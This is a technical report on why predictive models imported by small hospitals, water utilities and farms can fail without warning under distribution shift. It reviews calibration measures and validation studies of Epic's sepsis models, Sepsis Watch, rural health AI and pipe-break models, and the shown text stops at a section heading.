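# Moving predictive models from data-rich operators to data-poor ones without hidden failure

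## What can change when a model moves, and why the failure can stay hidden

A predictive model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a patient will develop sepsis, whether a water main is leaking, or whether a cow has an udder infection. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes, and they usually need many of them. Organisations with few records therefore tend to import a model fitted to another organisation's data. An imported model can fail without any outward sign, because it still produces estimates when it doesn't suit its new surroundings.

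Suppose a 20-bed rural hospital switches on its electronic records system's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The vendor fitted the model to patients at large city hospitals. The system shows a percentage beside every patient's name. Sicker patients mostly get higher percentages, and nurses recheck anyone above 30%. But nobody at the hospital knows whether three in ten patients with a score of 30% develop sepsis.

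The hospital is invented, but its position is common. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 69% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, and that 74% of those users had models from the company that supplies their records system. The smallest hospitals rely more on their records vendor. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that, among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 90% of critical access hospitals (remote hospitals with fewer than 25 beds) had models from that vendor, compared with 77% of the rest.

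The source operator is the organisation whose data trained the model. The target operator, or target site, is the organisation, usually smaller, that uses the model. A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is applied to.

### Ranking and calibration

A model can rank cases well and still give the wrong probabilities. Discrimination is how well it ranks cases that have the outcome above those that do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also called the c-statistic. If every patient who develops sepsis is paired with every patient who does not, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient who develops sepsis has the higher predicted risk. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well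 calibrated, about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although even the patients in most danger would then appear safe. Their less extreme worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It was developed on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had malignant tumours. The AUROC was high, at 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of the predicted risks.

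Two numbers describe the direction of such an error. Both come from a logistic regression of the observed outcomes on the model's own predictions, which *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives as

logit(p) = α + β × η

where p is the actual probability of the outcome, η is the predicted risk on the log-odds scale, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The calibration slope is β. Its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, and a slope above 1 means that they are too modest. The calibration intercept is the value of α when β is fixed at 1. It should be 0; a positive value means that predicted risks are too low overall, a negative value that they are too high. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 and an intercept of 0.81: about the right spread, at too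 low a level.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes calibration as a single number. An analyst sorts predictions into bins, takes the absolute gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. If 100 patients in a bin have an average predicted risk of 30% and eight of them have the outcome, the gap for that bin is 22 percentage points. Because the gaps are absolute, the ECE doesn't show whether predicted risks are too high or too low. Its value also depends on how the analyst chooses the bins.

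It matters whose cases go into these calculations. Internal validation tests a model on data from the population it was developed on, such as patients the developers held back from training. External validation uses patients from another place, period or setting. Local validation measures performance on the target operator's own cases. A vendor may have externally validated its model at ten hospitals, none of which resembles the 20-bed hospital. Local validation requires more recorded outcomes than many small sites have.

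### What can differ between two sites

X stands for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X) is the mix of inputs at a site, P(Y) is the outcome rate, and P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome for a case with given inputs. This section uses two examples besides the hospital. A small water utility imports a model that estimates whether a stretch of main is leaking from pipe age, material, flow and pressure. A dairy farm imports a model that estimates each cow's risk of mastitis, an udder infection, from her age, milk yield and the electrical conductivity of her milk.

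Sometimes only the inputs differ and P(Y|X) stays the same, which is called covariate shift. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tests a model from one hospital in others with different patients. One had younger patients and more African American patients, and another had an older population. The utility might have mostly plastic pipe where the source operator had cast iron, and the farm might have mostly young cows. The damage depends on how well the model captured the relation between inputs and outcome in the region where the new cases lie. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) shows a harmless case, in which a flexible curve had captured the true relation and still fit after the inputs moved. A leak model fitted to a network with only forty lengths of plastic pipe may not have captured the relation for plastic, so a utility with almost nothing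 but plastic pipe can't count on the same result.

Label shift is a change in the outcome rate, P(Y), while cases with the outcome look the same at both sites, and so do cases without it. For example, a disease may be rarer in one town but produce the same symptoms. The utility may have fewer leaks because a careful contractor laid its mains, but a leak still causes the usual drop in pressure. The farm may have fewer infected cows because its bedding is cleaner, but infection still changes the milk in the usual way. Developers can also create label shift themselves. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* notes that they often over-represent a rare outcome in the training data on purpose, so the rate in those data may not match even the source operator's own.

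In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same inputs carry a different risk. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) attributes this to differences in standards of care between centres and to factors that the data do not record. Fewer feverish patients become septic at a hospital that gives antibiotics early. A 30-year-old pipe is more likely to leak in corrosive soil, which the model can't account for if soil is not among its inputs. On the farm, a different bacterium may be more common and raise conductivity less, so a normal reading is weaker evidence of health. The definition of the outcome can also change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) cites the revised sepsis criteria, which replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction and so changed which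 patients count as having sepsis.

Finally, sites measure and record differently. Butler and colleagues open with a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators try importance weighting, which gives more weight to the source patients who most resemble the new ones, and gain little. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different data at each, and the remedy is to calibrate the measurements. In a more ordinary case, one clinic measures body mass index and another relies on patients' own reports. The utility's pressure loggers may report hourly where the source operator's reported every minute, and the farm's conductivity sensor may come from another manufacturer.

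Patterns of missing data can also change between operators. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) shows that a change in what staff record, and when, alters both the observed inputs and their relation to the outcome, even if the patients and their outcomes stay the same. If one hospital orders a blood test for everybody and another orders it only for patients who worry the doctor, a missing result means something different at each hospital.

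Large, well-equipped institutions have this problem too. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) built *ARMD-Predict*, a set of models of antibiotic resistance, from the records of four US academic medical centres. One centre had no vital signs in its data, and the team dropped them from the pooled models. The share of outcome labels inferred by rule, without a direct laboratory test of the antibiotic, also ranged from 7.1% at one centre to 21.4% at another.

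Real transfers seldom involve only one kind of shift. Butler and colleagues consider combinations more common than not in healthcare, so a correction that assumes only one thing has changed may not be enough.

### A worked example: only the outcome rate differs

Suppose that 20% of the cases in the training data had the outcome, that 5% have it at the target site, and that nothing else differs. If the model was well calibrated on the training data, a patient at the target site with a predicted risk of 30% has a real risk of about 8%.

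The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. A risk of 30% is odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The prior odds, before anyone looks at the patient, were 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 in training and are 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 at the target site, so the ratio of target to training odds is 0.21. Multiplying 0.43 by 0.21 gives odds of 0.09, a probability of about 8.3%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives this adjustment, which needs no new model, from Bayes' rule.

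Counting patients gives the same answer. Among 1,000 source patients, 200 have sepsis and 800 do not. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 share a pattern of signs, 30 with sepsis and 70 without, so the model gives the pattern a risk of 30%. The pattern occurs in 15% of septic patients and 8.75% of the others. Among 1,000 target patients, 50 have sepsis and 950 do not, so at the same rates the pattern occurs in 7.5 septic patients and about 83 others. The risk for target patients with the pattern is therefore 7.5 out of 90.6, or 8.3%. Staff who trusted the 30% would expect about 27 septic patients in this group.

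| Predicted risk (outcome rate 20% in training) | Actual risk (outcome rate 5% at the target site) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 17.4% |
| 80% | 45.7% |

Both columns rise together because multiplying all odds by the same positive number keeps patients in the same order, so correcting the risks doesn't change the AUROC. The move itself also leaves the AUROC unchanged, apart from chance. Septic patients have the same spread of scores at both sites, and so do the others, so a random pair of one septic patient and one other patient is as likely as before to be in the right order. If the model was well calibrated on its training data, the calibration slope at the new site is still 1, and the whole error is in the calibration intercept, which becomes the logarithm of 0.21, about −1.56.

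Decisions still suffer. By Van Calster and colleagues' reasoning, a ward that acts on every risk above 10% accepts up to ten interventions for each patient who needs one. At the target site, a patient with a score of 10% has a real risk of 2.3%, or one in 44. The reverse move is more dangerous, because it makes high-risk patients look safe. If a model trained where 5% of patients have the outcome moves to a site where 20% do, a patient with a score of 8.3% has a real risk of 30%.

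Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) saw the same pattern in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, where they trained neural networks for 30 medical image tasks and varied the mix of classes in the test data. Calibration error generally grew with the gap between class frequencies in development and deployment, while the AUROC remained a reliable measure of ranking. They also reviewed 53 research works that had used the same datasets, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration, which means adjusting a model's output probabilities without retraining it.

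### What the inputs alone can show

A target operator has inputs from the first day but gets outcomes only later, if at all. In principle, it can detect a different mix of inputs immediately by comparing the patients' ages or the pipes' materials with a description of the training data. Changes in measurement often leave traces too, such as an empty column or values in the wrong unit, but subtler changes may not. If nurses at one hospital score consciousness more severely than nurses at another, the inputs look the same as if the patients were sicker.

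Label shift can be detected indirectly through the inputs, because their overall mix depends on how many cases have the outcome. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses a model's predictions on cases without recorded outcomes to estimate how the outcome rate has changed. The estimate depends on the assumption that cases with the same outcome look alike at both sites. Concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, and *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) concludes that adapting to it is impossible without outcomes from the target site.

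*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete knowledge of the source data and the target inputs is not enough to determine a model's accuracy at the target, unless some assumption about the shift fixes P(Y|X) there. In the sepsis example, the pattern of signs occurred in 10% of source patients and occurs in 9.1% of target patients. If only the outcome rate changed, target patients with the pattern have a risk of 8.3% and the overall rate is 5%. If only the mix of inputs changed, their risk is still 30% and the overall rate is 19.9%. The inputs are the same in both cases, so if this pattern is the only input, collecting inputs from more target patients would not show which case holds.

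### Hidden failure

A hidden failure occurs when a model's errors harm decisions while its outputs and routine indicators look normal. A visible failure, such as an error message, a missing score or a refusal to process a case, prompts someone to call the vendor. The 20-bed hospital gets no such prompt. Its scores lie between 0 and 100%, its patients are listed in a sensible order, and the AUROC in the vendor's brochure may even be correct for this site.

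Common software makes the hidden kind more likely. XGBoost, the method behind *ARMD-Predict*, builds a model out of many small decision trees, and at each fork it learns a default branch for cases in which the value is missing. A site that never records a vital sign would get a complete set of predictions from a model that relies on it. (Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues avoided this particular trap by leaving vital signs out.)

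The definition includes harm because many shifts cause none. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) centres on this distinction, since an alarm that sounds at every change in the inputs interrupts the service needlessly when the change is harmless. Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones usually requires observed outcomes, and small operators have few of them.

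Data-poor operators have few outcomes to check a model against. A hospital with 400 relevant admissions a year and a 5% sepsis rate sees 20 cases a year. A test with about that many cases can leave a model's calibration very uncertain. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports a test on 160 women, 23 of whom had the disease. The calibration slope was 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 1.09. That interval is compatible both with predictions that are far too extreme (a slope near 0.11) and with predictions that have the right spread (a slope of 1). Water managers can be worse off. *Time Series Predictions in Unmonitored Sites* (Willard, Varadharajan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the US Geological Survey's streamflow network covers less than 1% of the country's stream reaches, so most places where a flow model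 might be useful have nothing to check it against.

Outcomes also arrive late or are never recorded. Laboratory results on antibiotic resistance take one to three days. A model that predicts death within 14 days needs at least two weeks of follow-up, and when a small hospital transfers its sickest patients, their outcomes may be in another hospital's files. A slow leak is recorded only after somebody digs. A cow with a mild infection may recover before anyone tests her milk, and the farm then records her as healthy.

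A failure can also stay hidden because nobody checks for it. In the 2024 hospital survey, 59% of critical access hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated its accuracy on local data, compared with 74% of other hospitals. Among independent hospitals, 41% had done so, compared with 76% of hospitals in a larger system. (These percentages appear to count hospitals that had checked all or most of their models.) After the model went live, 47% of critical access hospitals monitored it, compared with 61% of others. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, the health policy researcher Paige Nong and her team suggested that possible reasons for skipping a thorough evaluation include cost and a lack of technical capacity.

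Interpreting calibration results correctly takes skill. The gestational diabetes paper reports a calibration intercept of −1.83 and says the model underestimates risk, but a negative intercept normally indicates overestimation. The ECE of 0.341 confirms that the model overestimates risk, because an average gap that large cannot occur if the average prediction is below the observed rate of about 14%. If trained researchers can publish this mistake, a hospital's only IT officer can hardly be expected to catch it between other jobs.

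Even the survey's figures may overstate local evaluation at the smallest hospitals. The question covered evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system", so a 20-bed hospital in a large system could truthfully answer yes even if the evaluation used mostly patients from the system's larger hospitals.

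## What happened when hospital models moved to other hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case of a hospital model moving to other hospitals. Epic Systems supplies electronic records to about two-fifths of the US inpatient market and released the model's first version to its customers in 2018. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model was developed on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. It was a penalized logistic regression that multiplied facts from a patient's record by fixed weights and converted the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Every hospital got the same weights. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

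### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's medical centre. They described their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), as the first independent validation of the model. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the alert threshold Michigan had adopted, a score of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays, or roughly 6,900, of which about 840 involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases, or about 1,700. The researchers also found its calibration poor.

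Epic objected that Michigan's threshold was low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before it turns the model on. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but the model would also miss more than 67% of cases. A different threshold would not have raised the AUROC either.

Epic also told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 Michigan patients "who otherwise might have been missed". That is 7% of the 2,552 septic stays, the same share the researchers had reported for patients whom the model caught and clinicians missed. Epic and the researchers seem to have agreed on this number, but they disagreed about whether catching those patients justified alerts in 6,900 stays.

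The definition of sepsis is a more serious complication. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said that Epic's developers counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but used a different definition of sepsis onset.

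The drop from around 0.8 to 0.63 reflects both a change of hospital and a change in how performance was measured, and the study can't separate their effects. Michigan is also a large academic centre with far more data and staff than most hospitals, so the result isn't evidence about small ones.

### Shortcut learning

A second Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues (2024), looked more closely at timing, using scores the model had already produced for about 77,000 hospitalized adults, nearly 5% of whom developed sepsis. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when they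 counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflect whether a clinician already thinks the patient has sepsis. The first version did use antibiotics as an input. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) points out that clinicians already suspect sepsis by the time they test or treat a patient for it, so a prediction made then adds little.

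Researchers call this kind of problem shortcut learning. A model picks up a signal that predicts the outcome in its training data, but for a reason that makes the prediction useless or unreliable elsewhere. For example, an order for antibiotics predicts sepsis very well because a doctor has usually seen something worrying, so a model that uses the order scores better when tested on old records.

Shortcuts make a model fragile when it moves, because they depend on what the staff do. If a model has learned to treat an order for a lactate test as a warning sign, it will give too many patients high scores at a hospital that tests everyone with a fever. At a hospital where one doctor covers the whole building at night, tests are ordered late, so the high scores come late too. A casual check of the records would not reveal either problem, because septic patients would still tend to have high scores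 by the time they left hospital.

The fall from 87% to 62% is not all due to shortcuts, however. Patients who have had sepsis for a day are sicker than patients who are about to develop it, so even a model that used only pulse and blood pressure would pick them out more easily. The further fall to 53% suggests shortcuts more strongly, though it too comes partly from restricting the model to earlier and sparser data. These results support Wiens's suspicion but don't prove it.

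### One model at nine hospitals

Lyons and colleagues (2023) measured the first version of Epic's model at nine hospitals in one network, so they didn't have to compare a vendor's figures with someone else's. They used more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

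Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) later obtained the figures for each hospital from the study's research team and published them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The table lists the hospitals from most encounters to fewest.

| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
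| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |

At hospitals A and B, the model did little better than guessing. The researchers' explanation is that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. Someone on chemotherapy, for example, can have a fever, a fast pulse and abnormal blood counts without being septic. A higher sepsis rate can't be the direct cause, since it doesn't change the AUROC by itself.

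The pattern is also less useful for forecasting than it looks. Across all nine hospitals, the correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is about −0.8, but without hospitals A and B it is only about −0.2. Hospitals H and I had almost the same number of encounters and fairly similar sepsis rates, yet one had an AUROC of 0.60 and the other 0.72, so a manager who knew only a hospital's size and sepsis rate could not have told which AUROC to expect.

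Lyons and colleagues suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. That would benefit many small hospitals, but it concerns only how well the models rank patients by risk. A model could have a better AUROC at a small hospital with little sepsis than at a large one and still be worse calibrated there.

### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health in New York reviewed 22 studies of seven Epic models. For the five models with more than one study, they combined the AUROCs and compared the results with the figures in Epic's documentation.

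| Epic model | AUROC from Epic | Combined AUROC in outside tests | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End of life | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Sepsis was not the only bad case, although the deterioration model matched its advertised figure on average and the readmission model came close. For each model where the review gives the number of sites, Epic's figures came from three or fewer, so it isn't surprising that they didn't predict results at a wider group of hospitals.

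The last column matters more to a hospital considering importing one of these models. For each of the five models, at least 93% of the variation between results was beyond what chance could explain. Some of that variation reflects unusual groups of patients. The 0.63 for the deterioration model came from 500 people with COVID-19, and the 0.51 for the readmission model came from 467 people receiving antibiotics outside hospital. But the deterioration model's results also ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system.

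The review includes two comparisons between hospitals of different sizes, and their results differ. Among the seven Yale hospitals, the two with the fewest encounters, about 10,000 and 11,000, had the lowest AUROCs, 0.77 and 0.72. They also sent the largest shares of patients to intensive care, so size may not be the reason. In another study, the same model had an AUROC of 0.83 at both the University of Michigan and Hurley Medical Center, which had a quarter as many encounters.

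The same cut-off can also give very different results at two sites. In a group of Stanford patients with metastatic cancer, the end-of-life model with a cut-off of 45 flagged 63% of those who died within a year and 30% of those who did not. Among people aged 65 or over in the south-eastern US, the same cut-off flagged 23% of those who died and 2% of those who did not. A clinic that copied another site's cut-off could therefore refer far more or far fewer patients to palliative care than it intended.

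Because most of the 22 studies did not report calibration, Patel and colleagues left it out of their analysis. They warn that poor results may have gone unpublished, in which case the true averages are lower.

### Models that hospitals adapt to their own data

Epic responded to the review by saying that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. This is a fair point, because the second version of the sepsis model, from 2022, is a set of decision trees that each hospital system can fit to its own past patients. But as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

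They followed the second version at four health systems, across 227,091 encounters, just after each had switched it on. The old version ran silently in the background and scored the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, which suggests that it depends much less on the shortcut.

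Even so, the score threshold needed to catch 60% of septic patients varied widely between sites: 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients, and the software would not have shown that anything was wrong.

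The model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour unless the laboratory has returned a complete blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour and had no count. These patients made up 10% of septic patients at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The share might be higher at a small rural hospital with no laboratory technician on site at night.

All four systems had fitted the model to their own patients beforehand, so the study doesn't show how it would perform without that step. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for the fitting. A 20-bed hospital with 400 admissions and, say, 5,000 emergency visits a year would need about six and a half years to collect that many, and by then the oldest records might no longer describe how the hospital works. If it belongs to a system with larger hospitals, it could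 share a fitted model with them, but most of the data would again come from other hospitals.

Dutta, McMurry and Tasi tested a locally trained second version of the model in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Even with local training, how well it ranked patients by risk, the share of its alerts that were correct and how much warning it gave all varied considerably with the definition of sepsis. A hospital can therefore compare its own AUROC with a published one only if both are based on the same definition.

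Evidence from surgery is similar. The PERISCOPE models estimate a patient's risk of infection within 7 and 30 days of an operation, using information available before and during it. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection* found that updating the models with local data improved their performance and their usefulness for decisions. The paper attributes the need for updating to differences in patients, procedures and electronic records, so a hospital could safely skip updating only if all three matched those where the models were developed.

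Some surgical models need less help. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of models for infections and other complications after abdominal and general surgery. It contrasts PERISCOPE with GloSSI, which stayed comparatively stable in new settings. Few of the studies could show whether a model was stable in this way. Only 15 of the 45 tested the main model on later patients, at another centre or through independent investigators. Nine reported calibration, and none measured whether patients fared better when staff used the predictions.

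### Sepsis Watch at four community sites

The strongest counter-example to the Epic results is Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model from Duke Health in North Carolina. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, higher at every site than at any hospital in the studies of Epic's first version. The paper concludes that the model is portable.

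The setting probably explains part of the difference. Many people come to an emergency department with a sprained wrist or a cut that needs stitches, and it is easy to rank a septic patient above them. Ranking is harder on a hospital ward, where nearly everyone is ill. Wong, Currey and colleagues saw the same pattern with Epic's second version. It did best at MetroHealth, where half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less and 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, where it did worst. Sepsis that begins before patients arrive also seems easier to predict than sepsis that starts during a long hospital stay. AUROCs of 0.93 in an emergency department and 0.63 for inpatients therefore reflect rather different tasks, and the gap between them is a poor measure of which model transfers better.

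The people who ran the test may also have affected the results. Mark Sendak, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier led the introduction of Sepsis Watch at Duke. A team with that experience knows what each input means and can spot a laboratory value that arrives in the wrong unit. A small hospital that installs a model from a vendor doesn't get the same attention, so its results might be worse even with identical software.

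Despite the high AUROCs, most alerts would have been false. Valan and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve of between 0.177 and 0.252. This measure is roughly the share of flagged patients who really have the condition, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, so on average about four out of five flagged patients would not have had sepsis. That is normal for a rare condition, but staff who have heard only that the model is "96% accurate" would not expect it.

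The abstract reports both of these ranking measures but no calibration figure. Good ranking at four sites is evidence that the relation between inputs and sepsis carried over from Duke, but it doesn't show whether the predicted risks were accurate. Summa's departments weren't small either, averaging about 51,000 encounters each in the data.

### Rural and small hospitals

Direct evidence from rural hospitals is scarce. Brown and Davis (2025), in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, searched for studies from 2010 to April 2025 that developed, tested or used AI in rural US healthcare. Of 2,601 candidates, 26 qualified, and 14 of those concerned predictive models. Only one of the 14, a 2012 study predicting which trauma patients would need a massive blood transfusion, tested its model on patients from a different place. Three others tested their models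 on later data, and most of the rest did only internal validation.

Two of the 14 studies compared rural and urban performance directly. One tested a model that predicted how much healthcare COVID-19 patients would use. The other tested a model that recommended counties for intervention as infections rose, so it wasn't a hospital model. Two more studies compared a model's results in a rural area with previously published figures, found significant differences, and called for models built for particular regions and populations. Brown and Davis write that studies did not always find a gap between rural and urban patients, but that where a gap was statistically significant, the models did better for urban patients.

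These few studies agree on the direction of the effect, although they used different outcomes and methods. Their results seem to conflict with the suggestion by Lyons and colleagues that sepsis models may work best where patients are less ill. Both could be true, since a rural hospital may have simpler cases and also record them less completely. Nobody has tested the same model, with the same outcome definition, at enough rural hospitals to say which effect is larger.

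The studies of Epic's models don't fill the gap. The smallest sample of general inpatients in the tables by Patel and colleagues has 8,314 cases and came from Denver Health, which serves a large city. A hospital with 400 admissions a year would take more than 20 years to accumulate that many cases. The review's studies with only a few hundred patients cover narrow groups, such as people with COVID-19 or cancer, at large institutions.

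The shortage is partly due to hospital size. Half of the 26 rural studies reported unreliable or insufficient data as an obstacle, and eight reported a lack of data science expertise. The hospitals where an imported model is hardest to check are therefore also the least likely to appear in the published evidence.

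## What happened when water utility and farm models moved elsewhere

Small water utilities, like small hospitals, are short of data largely because the event they want to predict is rare. A pipe failure model estimates which mains will break in the next few years, so that the utility can replace those first. Fitting one requires a large network and records of which pipe each break was on. Laven (2024) notes in *Practical Application of Machine Learning to Water Pipe Failure Prediction* that this combination is relatively uncommon among the world's 30,000 or more utilities. Researchers have tested whether models fitted to other utilities' records can instead predict breaks at a utility left out of the fitting, but few have run the equivalent test for rural hospitals.

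### Pooled data or a single source

Daulat, Rokstad and colleagues (2023) used the records of nine Norwegian utilities in *Evaluating the generalizability and transferability of water distribution deterioration models*. The same team describes the utilities as small to medium-sized in *One model fits all*. They used a random survival forest, a large set of decision trees that together estimate how likely a pipe is to remain unbroken for a given number of years. This method can use data from pipes that have not broken yet, which are usually the majority.

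The researchers fitted nine models to pooled data from several utilities and nine to data from one utility each. They tested the pooled models and three of the single-utility models on utilities outside the training data. The researchers judged the pooled models sufficiently accurate at predicting breaks there. The single-utility models had limitations, but a model trained on data from a large, representative utility with detailed records did as well as the pooled ones.

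A small utility would find that exception hard to use. It can compare the age and material of its pipes with the source operator's, but soil, pressure and workmanship also matter and are often missing from the records. A model trained on several networks is safer, because those networks are unlikely to all differ from the target in the same way. The study tested only three single-source models elsewhere, too few to show how large or how similar a source has to be.

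Chen, Vladeanu and colleagues (2022) got a less encouraging result for borrowed data in *Performance Evaluation of Pipe Break Machine Learning Models*. They worked at Xylem, a water technology company that was developing related services. For six utilities, they compared models fitted to one utility's own records, to all six utilities' records, and to a sample from several utilities that matched the first one's mix of pipe materials. Adding outside data changed performance only marginally, even when the materials matched. The number of breaks in the utility's own records affected accuracy most.

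The two results are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Chen and colleagues asked what outside data add for a utility that already has break records, while Daulat and colleagues asked how well a model predicts breaks at a utility whose records were not used to train it. Using outside data can be worthwhile in the second case even if it is nearly pointless in the first.

Networks also differ in how predictable they are. *Pipe Deterioration Modelling In Heterogeneous Water Distribution Networks* (Lombardini, Cappello and colleagues, 2026) applied one framework, with the same inputs and four algorithms, to networks in northern and southern Italy. The accuracy of all four algorithms differed significantly between the networks. The researchers point to differences in pipe deterioration, utility operations and data quality.

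### Why earlier breaks matter

Daulat and colleagues also found that pipes with and without earlier breaks behave very differently. Part of the reason is probably statistical. Suppose that 900 of a utility's 1,000 pipes have a 1% chance of breaking each year, and that the other 100 lie in unmapped corrosive soil and have a 10% chance. In the first year, about nine of the 900 and ten of the 100 break. If repairs return them to their former condition, those 19 pipes have an average risk of 5.7% the following year, compared with 1.8% for the other 981. The averages differ because the pipes that broke are more likely to lie in corrosive soil, which the utility's records don't show. Physical damage may add to the difference, for example if a repair leaves corroded pipe on either side of the new piece.

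Break history is therefore a valuable input, but it transfers poorly between utilities. Many utilities began recording breaks decades after they laid their oldest pipes, a gap that statisticians call left truncation. "No earlier breaks" can mean that a pipe is sound or that nobody was recording breaks. A utility that started its records last month would have to enter zero for every pipe. In the example, an imported model would then, without an error message, give the 19 pipes a risk of 1.8% when their real risk was 5.7%.

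Daulat and colleagues adjusted their data for left truncation. Laven used a simpler method, based only on breaks from the previous one, three and five years, partly because new utilities would be more likely to have that data.

### One model for six utilities

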